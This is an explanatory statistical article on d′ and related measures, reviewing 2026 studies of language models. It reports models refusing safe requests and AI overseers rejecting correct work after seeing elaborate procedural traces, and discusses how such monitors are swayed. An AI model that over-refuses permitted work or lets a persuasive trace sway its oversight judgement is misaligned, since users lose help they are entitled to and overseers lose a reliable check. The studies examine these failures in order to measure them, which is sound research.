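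Weng and colleagues used labelled examples from one benchmark to choose the best wording and a calibration method, such as temperature scaling, for each model. The average calibration error was 0.042 on new cases from that benchmark but 0.133 on a different one. A d′ on log-odds is the same at any temperature, so it doesn't need temperature scaling.

Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't remove the advantage of bunched scores. The bold classifier still has a d′ of 9.9, because its scores still take only two values. The hesitant classifier's d′ drops from 4.3 to 3.4, because the conversion stretches the upper end of its range more than the middle.

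The more serious weakness of log-odds is that they exaggerate tiny differences near 0 and 1. If the bold classifier had given its one mistaken case a score of 0.999999 instead of 0.99, its d_a on probabilities would barely change, from 9.9 to 9.8, but on log-odds it would fall to 4.8. One argument for this sensitivity comes from Martin-Maroto and colleagues, who maintain that a given amount of overconfidence is far more dangerous near certainty than near 50%. Their own measure would jump from 1 to 10,000 in this example.

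But using log-odds also lowers d_a when correct answers differ in confidence. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes, giving half of the positives 0.99 and the other half 0.999999, and half of the negatives 0.01 and the other half 0.000001. Its d_a is 198 on probabilities and only 4.0 on log-odds. For most purposes, those two levels of confidence differ little when both are right, so such a large fall is hard to defend.

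Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so d′ on log-odds is undefined unless researchers change them. They can cap the scores, for instance at 0.001 and 0.999, but the choice of cap affects d′. In the last example, that cap would raise d′ on log-odds from 4.0 to about 10. A published value should therefore come with the cap and the number of scores it affected.

Converting AUC into d′ avoids the problem at the ends of the scale, because AUC depends only on the order of the cases. Calculated this way, d′ is infinite for the hesitant classifier and 3.3 for the bold one. But rounding the scores to yes or no still lowers d′, which falls from 2.56 to 1.81 in the table of six scores.

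## How uncertain is a measured D-prime?

A d′ from a small test can easily be off by half a unit, because a different sample of cases would have different means and spreads. Simple formulas can estimate this uncertainty, but they assume bell-shaped scores and independent cases. They fail when a system makes no mistakes or uses only a few different scores.

### The standard error

For a d′ calculated from means and standard deviations, the standard error (how much the value would typically vary between repeated tests) is approximately

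SE = √((n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d′²/(2(n₁ + n₀)))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The first term reflects chance variation in the two means, and the second reflects chance variation in the standard deviation.

With 50 cases per group and a d′ of 2, the first term is 100/2,500 = 0.04 and the second is 4/200 = 0.02. The standard error is √0.06, or about 0.24. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1.5 to 2.5. With groups of equal size, the highest possible accuracy is 77% at a d′ of 1.5 and 89% at a d′ of 2.5.

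CBU statistics Wiki's *Formula for the standard error of a Cohen's d* gives a version from a handbook on combining studies that produces slightly larger standard errors. With 50 cases per group, the result is 0.25 instead of 0.24, and with ten it is 0.59 instead of 0.55.

The standard error of d′ depends most on the size of the smaller group. At a d′ of 2, it is 0.08 for a test with 500 positives and 500 negatives, but 0.32 for one with 10 positives and 990 negatives. Adding more negatives to the second test would barely reduce its standard error.

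If d′ comes from a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the uncertainty is larger because yes and no answers contain less information than scores. Tan and Pizlo start from the chance variation in each rate and convert it to z-scores with a straight-line approximation. This leads to

SE = √(H(1 − H)/(n₁φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ(z(F))²))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Here are both standard errors for the 70/50 classifier, with the threshold at 60 for the rates:

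| Cases per group | SE from scores | 95% interval | SE from rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 to 3.07 | 0.68 | 0.68 to 3.32 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 1.52 to 2.48 | 0.30 | 1.41 to 2.59 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.85 to 2.15 | 0.10 | 1.81 to 2.19 |

If D-prime is calculated from hit and false-alarm rates with 50 cases per group, moving the threshold to 70 would raise its standard error to about 0.43. The false-alarm rate would then be only 2.3%, and at that level one extra false alarm changes the z-score a lot. Tan and Pizlo call their estimate a lower bound because it includes only sampling error. It leaves out, for example, error caused by an observer's threshold drifting during the test.

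Comparing two systems takes more cases than measuring one. If each has a d′ of about 2 on its own sample of 50 cases per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.24 × √2, or about 0.35, so a gap smaller than about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Testing both systems on the same cases usually helps, because a hard case tends to lower both scores.

### When a system makes no mistakes

A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 makes d′ = z(H) − z(F) infinite, because a bell curve never reaches zero, so no finite threshold puts the whole curve on one side.

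This happens often in small tests, even to mediocre classifiers. With its threshold at 50, the 70/50 classifier has a true hit rate of 97.7%, so it will catch every positive in about a third of tests with 50 positives. Each of those tests will give an infinite d′ instead of 2.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases in each group:

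H = (hits + 0.5)/(n₁ + 1), F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(n₀ + 1)

For ordinary results it changes little. With 42 hits and 8 false alarms in groups of 50, it lowers d′ from 1.99 to 1.93. But for a perfect result, the corrected d′ depends only on the number of cases:

| Cases per group | d′ for a perfect result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 7.4 |

A system that scores 6.2 may therefore be no better than one that scores 4.7, as it may just have been tested on more cases. A perfect result sets a lower limit on the true d′ but no upper limit. With 50 cases per group, a system with a true d′ below about 3.8 would get everything right less than 5% of the time, even with the best threshold, so "at least 3.8" is a more honest summary than "4.7". With 500 per group, the lower limit rises to about 5.5.

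Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear correction with an older rule that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The older rule replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d′, threshold and number of trials. The average d′ was always too low with the log-linear correction. With the older rule, it could be too high or too low and was usually further from the true value. For a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the averages were 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the older rule.

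The errors were much larger for observers who said yes to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the older rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials. The true hit rate was 99.6%, so most simulated experiments contained no misses, and the rule replaced their perfect hit rate with one that was too low. With 400 trials, the average rose to 0.95.

Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, describe such corrections as arbitrary. Hautus prefers to avoid needing one by collecting confidence ratings, which give several pairs of rates, and merging neighbouring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1. Avoiding perfect scores doesn't remove every problem, however. In *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show that the number of trials and the difficulty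 of the task can also distort d′.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the log-linear correction to measure how well 13 language models refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Ten models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, but cost limited three leading models to 28–30 requests. As a check, Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 on the same 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests. A model that received each request once and handled them all correctly would get a d′ of 6.0 on the larger set and 3.6 on the smaller one. The models' d′ values changed with the set of requests, and Gupta and Tanwisuth caution against comparing values from different sets.

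### A test of source memory

A ceiling on only one group can also make d′ misleading. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six language models could tell their own words from a user's. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and repeated the second. In others, it received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to say where the second word had come from. The model's own words were the positive group, so a false alarm was a user's word that the model claimed as its own.

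In the first experiment, the question came while the word was still in the conversation, and every model recognised all of its own words. With 144 trials of each kind per model and condition, the log-linear correction turned this hit rate of 1 into about 0.997, which has a z-score of about 2.7. Every model's d′ was therefore about 2.7 minus the z-score of its false-alarm rate.

In one condition, Google's Gemma 3 12B claimed 52% of the user's words as its own. By this calculation its d′ is still about 2.7, which would normally indicate good separation. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would have raised it to about 3.3. Ranjan and colleagues warn that d′ in this experiment reflects only false alarms and can't distinguish sensitivity from response bias. If a model became more willing to claim words, its false-alarm rate would rise but its hit rate could not, so a change in bias would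 look like worse memory.

The second experiment removed this ceiling by having the models go through a whole list of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Most models had a d′ near 0 unless they received feedback on their answers, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 on the shorter lists without feedback and 2.28 with it. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 with feedback, so it tended to swap the two labels.

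Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ for each of 200 runs and averaged the results. A run with a short list had only five test words of each kind, so the highest possible d′ was 2.8, and one mistake lowered it to 2.1. A model with a true d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold would average about 2.3 in such a test, close to Llama's result. The standard error of Llama's average with feedback was only 0.04, but it measures variation between runs and doesn't include the bias from having so few words in each.

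Pooling the answers from all the runs would raise the ceiling, but it would also lower the measured d′ if the threshold varies between runs. Suppose half of the runs use the 70/50 classifier with a threshold of 50 and the rest use a threshold of 70. Each half has a d′ of 2, but the pooled hit rate is 74% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of 1.3. Ranjan and colleagues chose not to pool, partly because pooled trials would not give a valid estimate of the uncertainty.

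### When cases come from the same source

The standard error formulas treat every case as new information. If a test has ten positives and ten negatives and someone enters each case five times, the means, the spreads and d′ stay the same. But with 50 cases per group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.24 for a d′ of 2, although the correct value is still 0.55.

Real cases are rarely exact copies, but five scans of one patient or five questions about one document are often similar. If scores from the same source have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in this example is about 0.4. Gupta and Tanwisuth paired each request with 72 different system prompts (instructions that set up a model's behaviour). This provides good evidence of how prompts affect the answers, but 72 answers to one request provide little evidence of how the model would handle other requests.

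The remedy is a grouped bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws cases at random from the test, with replacement, and recalculates d′ thousands of times to see how much it varies. A grouped bootstrap draws whole sources, such as patients, documents or publications, and includes all the cases from each source it draws.

Lin and colleagues resampled whole publications in their study of clinical photographs, because images from one publication share the conditions under which they were taken. In each of 5,000 rounds, they drew 51 publications with replacement, rebuilt both groups from them and recalculated d′. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.83 to 2.55, around a measured d′ of 2.15. The formula for independent cases would give 1.85 to 2.45.

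Part of the extra width may come from the method. Each pair of photographs of unrelated patients comes from two publications and is included in a round only if both publications are drawn, so an average round keeps about 40% of those pairs.

This kind of interval also does not account for choices that researchers made using the same data. Lin and colleagues weighted the parts of their score to maximise d′. This seems to have done little harm, since equal weights gave a d′ of 2.03, and fitting the weights without the publications used for testing gave 2.20.

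Resampling is a poor way to estimate the uncertainty of a perfect result. Every resample will be perfect too, so the interval will have almost no width, although the true d′ could be much lower.

### Scores that take only a few values

Language models tend to use very few of the values on a rating scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78–92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

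*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports the same pattern in 25 combinations of models and benchmarks. The models used between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared a single level. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave nearly constant confidence on all three benchmarks, and its accuracy of 62–66% matches the share of positive cases, as it would if the model gave almost every case the same answer.

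If every case gets the same score, the standard deviation and the difference between the means are both 0, so d′ is 0/0, which is undefined. If one case gets a different score, d′ is defined but hardly more meaningful. Suppose a judge gives 95 to all 50 positives and 49 of the 50 negatives, and 90 to the last negative. d_a is then 0.2, entirely because of that one case, and it would still be 0.2 if that case had scored 94 or 0.

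Coarse scores can also make d_a infinite by luck, as happens whenever the bold classifier makes no mistakes in a test. Before trusting a very high d′ from an AI judge, it's worth counting how many different scores the judge used.

Calculating d′ from rates avoids dividing by a spread of zero, but the result can depend heavily on the threshold. Dai and Wang used a version of d′, called meta-d′, that measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They counted confidence above 90% as high in one analysis, and only confidence above 95% as high in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of exactly 95% in 42% of its answers, so those answers counted as high in the first analysis and low in the second.

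Asking for finer numbers doesn't solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the scores ranked cases less well in all six combinations they tried. In one, a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.936 to 0.580, worse than random scores would get. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100. The shorter scale raised GPT-5.2's meta-d′ only from 1.84 to 1.92, but none of the seven models tested did better on the 0 to 100 scale.

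Sun and colleagues got finer scores by asking ten questions about each case and combining the answers using weights learned from labelled examples. The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% to 3%. But the new scores ranked cases better than the original confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations when the questions covered different aspects of the case, and in 9 when they were rewordings of the original question. Ten answers about one case still count as one case in the standard error calculation.

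## What has D-prime shown about AI systems that accuracy did not?

Five studies from 2026 used d′ and the criterion c to test whether language models' mistakes came from poor separation or from a badly placed threshold. System prompts, displayed explanations and changes to a model's internal activations mostly moved the threshold. How well the cases were separated differed a lot between models. But the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker than some of the studies suggest, and one study probably ranks two models in the wrong order.

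### Do system prompts help models recognise harmful requests?

A developer might tell a model in its system prompt to put safety first. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models to see which was happening. They used requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

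The 72 system prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each priority came in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for what to do when unsure. Across these versions, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, so the models became more inclined to refuse, while average d′ barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of priority had a larger effect on c, which averaged 0.55 with prompts to answer directly and 0.30 with prompts to refuse. All 13 models had a lower c with the prompts to refuse.

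If a model's d′ stays at 2.4, shifting c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises its refusal rate from 74% to 82% on unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% on safe ones. On the 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests that ten of the models received, accuracy would rise from 81% to 85%, and someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that the prompt had improved the model's judgement.

Switching models changed d′ far more than switching prompts did. Among the models that received all 850 requests, average d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The prompts had a small effect, with an average d′ of 2.46 for answering directly and 2.28 for asking for clarification.

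Part of that small effect may come from how the study counted responses. A model that asked a question about a dangerous request, or offered a safe alternative, counted as not refusing, so a model that spotted the danger and asked what the request was for would have looked as if it had missed it. Clarification prompts raised the share of responses that asked for more information from 32% to 47%. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their d′ describes refusals rather than the ability to recognise harm.

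The labels are also uncertain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. Most of the disagreements were about whether a response counted as safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth also list an AUC for each model, but they calculated it from d′, so it isn't an independent check.

### Models that act at the wrong time

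*Sensitivity or Criterion?* applies the same analysis to models deciding whether to use a tool. On a benchmark called When2Call, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%, but their criteria were 0.76 and −0.64. These figures imply that gemma-2-9b called the tool in about 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, compared with 86% and 58% for Phi-3.5-mini. The nearly identical accuracies don't show that gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

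Both models also have a d′ of only about 1. With a neutral threshold, their balanced accuracies would rise to about 69% and 67%, so poor separation is a bigger problem than the position of the threshold.

The researchers also built a test, FlipAct, to compare thresholds on a common scale. It has 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule scores each action from −3 to 3 by how much it would help. For each of 44 models, they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each score. A steeper curve means better sensitivity, and the criterion is the score at which the curve crosses 50%.

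Among the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, 18 were conservative. The median approval rate was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful ones. Models of the same size could have different criteria. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had accuracies of 61% and 64%, but the older one approved 44% of the actions it should have approved and 22% of those it shouldn't have, while the newer one approved 76% and 48%.

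A model that rarely answers "yes" may be biased against acting, or just toward the word "no". To tell these apart, the researchers reversed the question for 16 models so that "no" meant acting. For example, they asked whether using the tool would be a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B still mostly answered "no", so their apparent bias against acting was largely a bias toward the word. The other twelve were still biased against acting after the researchers allowed for this.

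The researchers then tried to move the threshold without changing sensitivity by steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it runs. On When2Call, steering increased how often the older Mistral Small called the tool from 37% to 55% of cases and lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by three points. However, the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so d′ stayed stable partly because of that choice.

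They also trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. This raised accuracy on new FlipAct questions by one to five points, because all four models were initially too conservative. Training the same models on the correct answers raised it by 17 to 24 points. The larger gain did not carry over to other benchmarks, but it suggests that misplaced thresholds caused only a small part of the errors on FlipAct.

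### AI overseers that reject correct work

Some companies use one language model to check another's work. The checking model, or overseer, often sees a procedural trace, which is the first model's account of its steps. A convincing trace might make the overseer miss errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five overseers and 19 tasks based on restaurant reviews. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. Rejecting a flawed recommendation was a hit, and rejecting a correct one was a false alarm.

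The table combines all five overseers in the condition where the reviews had no labels to show which restaurant they described.

| Trace | Accuracy | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

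Longer traces made the overseers more likely to reject recommendations, including correct ones. Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the criterion but not sensitivity, but their d′ values can't establish this. Each row of the table includes about 285 flawed recommendations. The overseers missed about four in the first row, three in the second and none in the last two. With no misses, d′ depends on the log-linear correction and the number of trials. A single miss in the last row would have lowered d′ from 2.7 to 2.3.

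The published figures for qwen3-next-80b imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7, but this isn't good evidence that the model lost an ability. It caught every flawed recommendation in both conditions, so its hit rate could not rise along with its false alarm rate. The two error rates describe the problem better than d′ does.

Without labels on the reviews, rejecting a correct recommendation was sometimes reasonable, because the overseers were told to verify claims against the evidence and could not tell which restaurant a review was about. They gave that reason for about 60% of the false rejections in this condition. With the most elaborate trace, adding labels lowered qwen3-next-80b's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%.

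With labels, the same model still rejected 25% of correct recommendations when given no trace and 65% when given the most elaborate one. This is better evidence of excessive suspicion, because the overseer could now check the claims. The study doesn't show whether a trace can hide a subtle error, since a review that exposed the flaw was always on screen.

### Who wrote this text?

*Represented but misread*, the study that told models a base rate, also compares models' answers with the information in their internal activations. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Calling an AI-written text "AI" counted as a hit. The score was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human", and d′ came from the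 AUC of these scores.

To measure what a model's activations contain, the study trained simple classifiers, called probes, on them. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. With the same plain prompt, the post-trained models' own answers had d′ values between −1.01 and 0.68.

Accuracy would have shown little about these models, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. AI wrote 239 of the 300 chat messages, so a model that always answered "AI" would be right about 80% of the time.

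The choice of threshold can't explain the negative values, because AUC doesn't depend on it. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper passages, so a random AI-written passage got a higher "AI" score than a random human-written one only about 24% of the time. The model's scores reflected real differences between the texts, but in the wrong direction. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although d′ rose in four of the 18 comparisons.

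Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, called almost every statement false. Half of the statements were true, so both models were right about 50% of the time, but OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus had −0.88. After post-training, these rose to 3.10 and 4.54. The probes had a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test allowed, both before and after post-training.

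The negated statements are better evidence than the authorship judgements of a gap between what a model represents internally and what it outputs. For chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73, higher than the typical probe's. Probes trained on newspaper passages also put the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in Google's Gemma 3 models. The activations contain information that separates the texts, but the models may have no general concept of AI writing. Other researchers also can't repeat the authorship tests on the same texts, because those are private, while the negated statements are public.

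### When AUC rises and accuracy falls

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The models were Llama 3 8B, in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its words. Correct answers were the positive group, so a hit was a correct answer that scored above a given cutoff.

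Paying people more for hits usually changes their criterion but not their d′. Cacioli predicted that raising the temperature would have the same effect on a model. Instead, both c and AUC changed. For the base Llama on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 had these effects:

| Temperature | Accuracy | AUC | d_a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.2% | 0.751 | 1.03 | −2.51 |
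| 2.0 | 33.6% | 0.857 | 1.57 | −1.43 |

The higher AUC does not mean the model knew more, as Cacioli points out. Temperature changes the model's answers, so it changes which cases are in each group. At the higher temperature, the model got about 1,280 more questions wrong. Many of the new mistakes probably contained unlikely words, which would make them easy to separate from correct answers.

For example, suppose someone doubles the 70/50 classifier's negative group by adding cases with a mean score of 30 and the usual standard deviation of 10. The classifier scores every old case as before, but its AUC rises from 0.92 to 0.96.

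The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which suggests that confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. At a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, the slopes were 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for the instruction-trained Llama and 0.78 for the base Llama. Cacioli suggests that models have learned some facts well and others barely, while their wrong answers have middling confidence. The evidence for unequal spreads is less clear for the base Llama, because a separate bell-curve fit gave a ratio of 1.17, which would mean that confidence varied more among its wrong answers.

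### Is Mistral really the better discriminator?

At a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, d_a and AUC rank the two instruction-trained models differently:

| | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| d_a | 1.97 | 1.39 |
| AUC implied by d_a | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Measured AUC | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| √2 × z(AUC) | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Calibration error | 0.112 | 0.089 |

When scores follow bell curves, d_a and AUC always give the same ranking, whatever the curves' widths, so unequal spreads alone can't cause this reversal. The large gaps between the implied and measured AUCs show that these scores don't fit bell curves well. By contrast, the base Llama's d_a of 1.45 implies an AUC of 0.85, close to the measured 0.836.

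Cacioli sorted the scores into 20 bins of equal width, which probably made the mismatch worse because many of the bins contained few of Mistral's answers. When most answers fall in one or two bins, the ROC curve has a large gap, and the bell-curve model estimates the curve's shape there from the few answers in the other bins.

Suppose the top confidence bin contains 90% of a model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and the top two bins together contain 96% and 84%. A z-ROC line through these two points has a slope of about 0.5 and gives a d_a of 1.6, which implies an AUC of 0.88. This calculation assumes that correct answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones even within the top bin. Joining the points with straight lines, which treats answers in the same bin as ties, gives an AUC of only 0.70. If finer bins still give about 0.70, confidence does not separate correct answers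 from wrong ones within the top bin, and d_a is too high.

Mistral's results fit this pattern. Its d_a was between 1.68 and 2.15, depending on the temperature, but fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli used bins with equal numbers of answers. AUC stayed about the same. With the original bins, the 95% interval for Mistral's d_a at the lowest temperature ran from 1.51 to 4.55. Cacioli recommends the lower estimates for Mistral but uses the higher value of 1.97 to argue that it is the more capable discriminator.

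The evidence favors Llama. It had the higher AUC at all five temperatures for which the paper lists TriviaQA results. In a separate four-choice test, Llama answered correctly 97.5% of the time and Mistral 94.5%. Mistral's small remaining lead on d_a is weak evidence, because even the lower estimates of its d_a imply AUCs of at least 0.85, far above its measured AUC.

Cacioli also argues that Mistral needs a different criterion rather than better capability. But neither model had to decide whether to accept its own answers. The criterion is a cutoff in the analysis, so Mistral has no decision to correct until someone uses its confidence to accept or reject answers.

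Other problems affect the exact values. A human check found that the automatic scoring had missed about 30% of the correct answers, which put them in the negative group. The printed formula for d_a also multiplies the wrong rate by the ratio of the spreads, given how the paper defines that ratio. This may be only a printing error, but it is another reason to rely on AUC here.

### Can the values be compared across studies?

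The five studies use the same symbols for quite different measurements:

| Study | Positive group | Hit | Source of d′ or d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Unsafe requests | Refusing | Yes-or-no decisions |
| *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | Cases that call for action | Acting | Yes-or-no decisions |
| Chen and colleagues | Flawed recommendations | Rejecting | Yes-or-no decisions |
| *Represented but misread* | AI-written texts | Answering "AI" | Continuous scores, through AUC |
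| Cacioli | The model's correct answers | Confidence above a cutoff | Continuous scores sorted into bins |

The value of d′ depends on how hard the cases are, so a d′ of 2.4 for refusing unsafe requests and a d′ of 1 for calling tools do not show that models are better at safety than at using tools. XSTest, for example, includes safe requests chosen because they look unsafe. The value also depends on whether d′ is computed from yes-or-no answers or from the underlying scores, since the scores can show a separation that the answers do not.

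Comparing models within a study is safer if they all judge the same cases. In Cacioli's study, the models received the same questions, but each model's positive group was the questions it answered correctly. A difference in AUC between two models could therefore come from which questions they got wrong as well as from how they assigned confidence.

The sign of c depends on which response counts as positive. Google's gemma-3-27b was conservative about approving actions in FlipAct and liberal about rejecting recommendations in Chen and colleagues' study. The two values of c have opposite signs, but the model leaned towards disapproval in both cases.

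It makes sense to call a model "cautious" only for a particular task and wording, because the model may not have a general tendency to be cautious. Across 18 models, the criterion (c) on FlipAct had almost no correlation with c on When2Call (−0.01), while the correlation for sensitivity was 0.67.

### Does an unchanged d′ mean an unchanged ability?

A test that finds no significant change in d′ may be too imprecise to detect one, which weakens the inference researchers often make that an intervention moved only the threshold. In the study that trained four models to imitate their steered copies, none showed a significant change in sensitivity on FlipAct. A further test could confirm that the change was small enough to ignore in only two of them.

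Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Represented but misread*, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changed d′ reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons. It rose in some of these and fell in others, so averaging the signed changes would have made d′ look more stable than it was.

Unequal spreads cause a different problem for d′ values calculated from yes-or-no decisions. Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula assumes a z-ROC slope of 1. If the slope for refusals were 0.6, similar to the slopes for Cacioli's instruction-trained models, the shift from answering prompts to refusing them would lower d′ by about 0.13 without any change in ability. In that case, an unchanged d′ would mean that ability had improved slightly.

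Even an accurate d′ describes only the score or decision that it came from. *Represented but misread* includes an experiment in which OLMo 2 learned from 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who wrote news articles. Here is the average d′ of its answers afterwards:

| Texts | Without the judgements | With the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 |
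| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

For chat messages, a probe of the model's activations had a d′ of 1.42 before training with the judgements and 1.32 after. This small change in the probe alone would not show that the model's answers now put the chat messages in the wrong order. The training had taught the model to rely on features that distinguish AI-written news, and those features were misleading in chat messages.

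The strongest evidence for a change in threshold alone comes from the models that imitated their steered copies. On six outside benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. On five of those benchmarks, they also used the probabilities of the possible answers to calculate AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold or assume equal spreads. They could rule out any change in AUC larger than 0.02. We can reasonably conclude that, on those benchmarks, the training made these models readier to act without making them noticeably better or worse at telling when they should.

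## Which measure fits which decision?

Most people who use d′ to assess a classifier must also make a decision, such as where to set the threshold or whether to believe a stated probability. A different measure may suit that decision better.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) match measures to decisions by asking whether people decide each case on its own or have a fixed number of places to fill, and whether they already know the threshold when they choose a model. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences not devoted to health, more than half of the papers reported accuracy, which fits a decision only when both kinds of error are equally bad.

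### Comparing scorers before choosing a threshold

A developer who can set the threshold later needs to know how well each scorer ranks positives above negatives. AUC measures this directly, and d_a does too if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Sometimes only the ranking matters. For example, a fraud team that can check 50 payments a day will check the 50 with the highest scores, however high or low those scores are.

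Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree with researchers who call AUC misleading when positives are rare. They argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that AUC is meant to measure separation, and rarity doesn't change that. But they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUC leaves out the consequences of errors.

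Flores and colleagues object that, when scores are calibrated, the model's own scores determine how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm in AUC. This is because AUC is then equivalent to an average cost of errors over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model gives each score. AUC or d_a can narrow a list of scorers, but the final choice depends on the threshold and the costs.

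### Running a detector at a fixed threshold

Once the threshold is fixed, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe the detector's decisions. Combining them into one number requires judging how bad each error is. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the share of all cases that are hits minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are false alarms. Here t is the probability at which people start to act.

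Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A false alarm therefore counts one-ninth as much as a hit. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones:

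net benefit = 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.44

Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage over that approach is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers with no extra false alarms. Its lead looks much larger in accuracy (79% against 49%) because accuracy treats an unnecessary operation as equally bad as a missed cancer.

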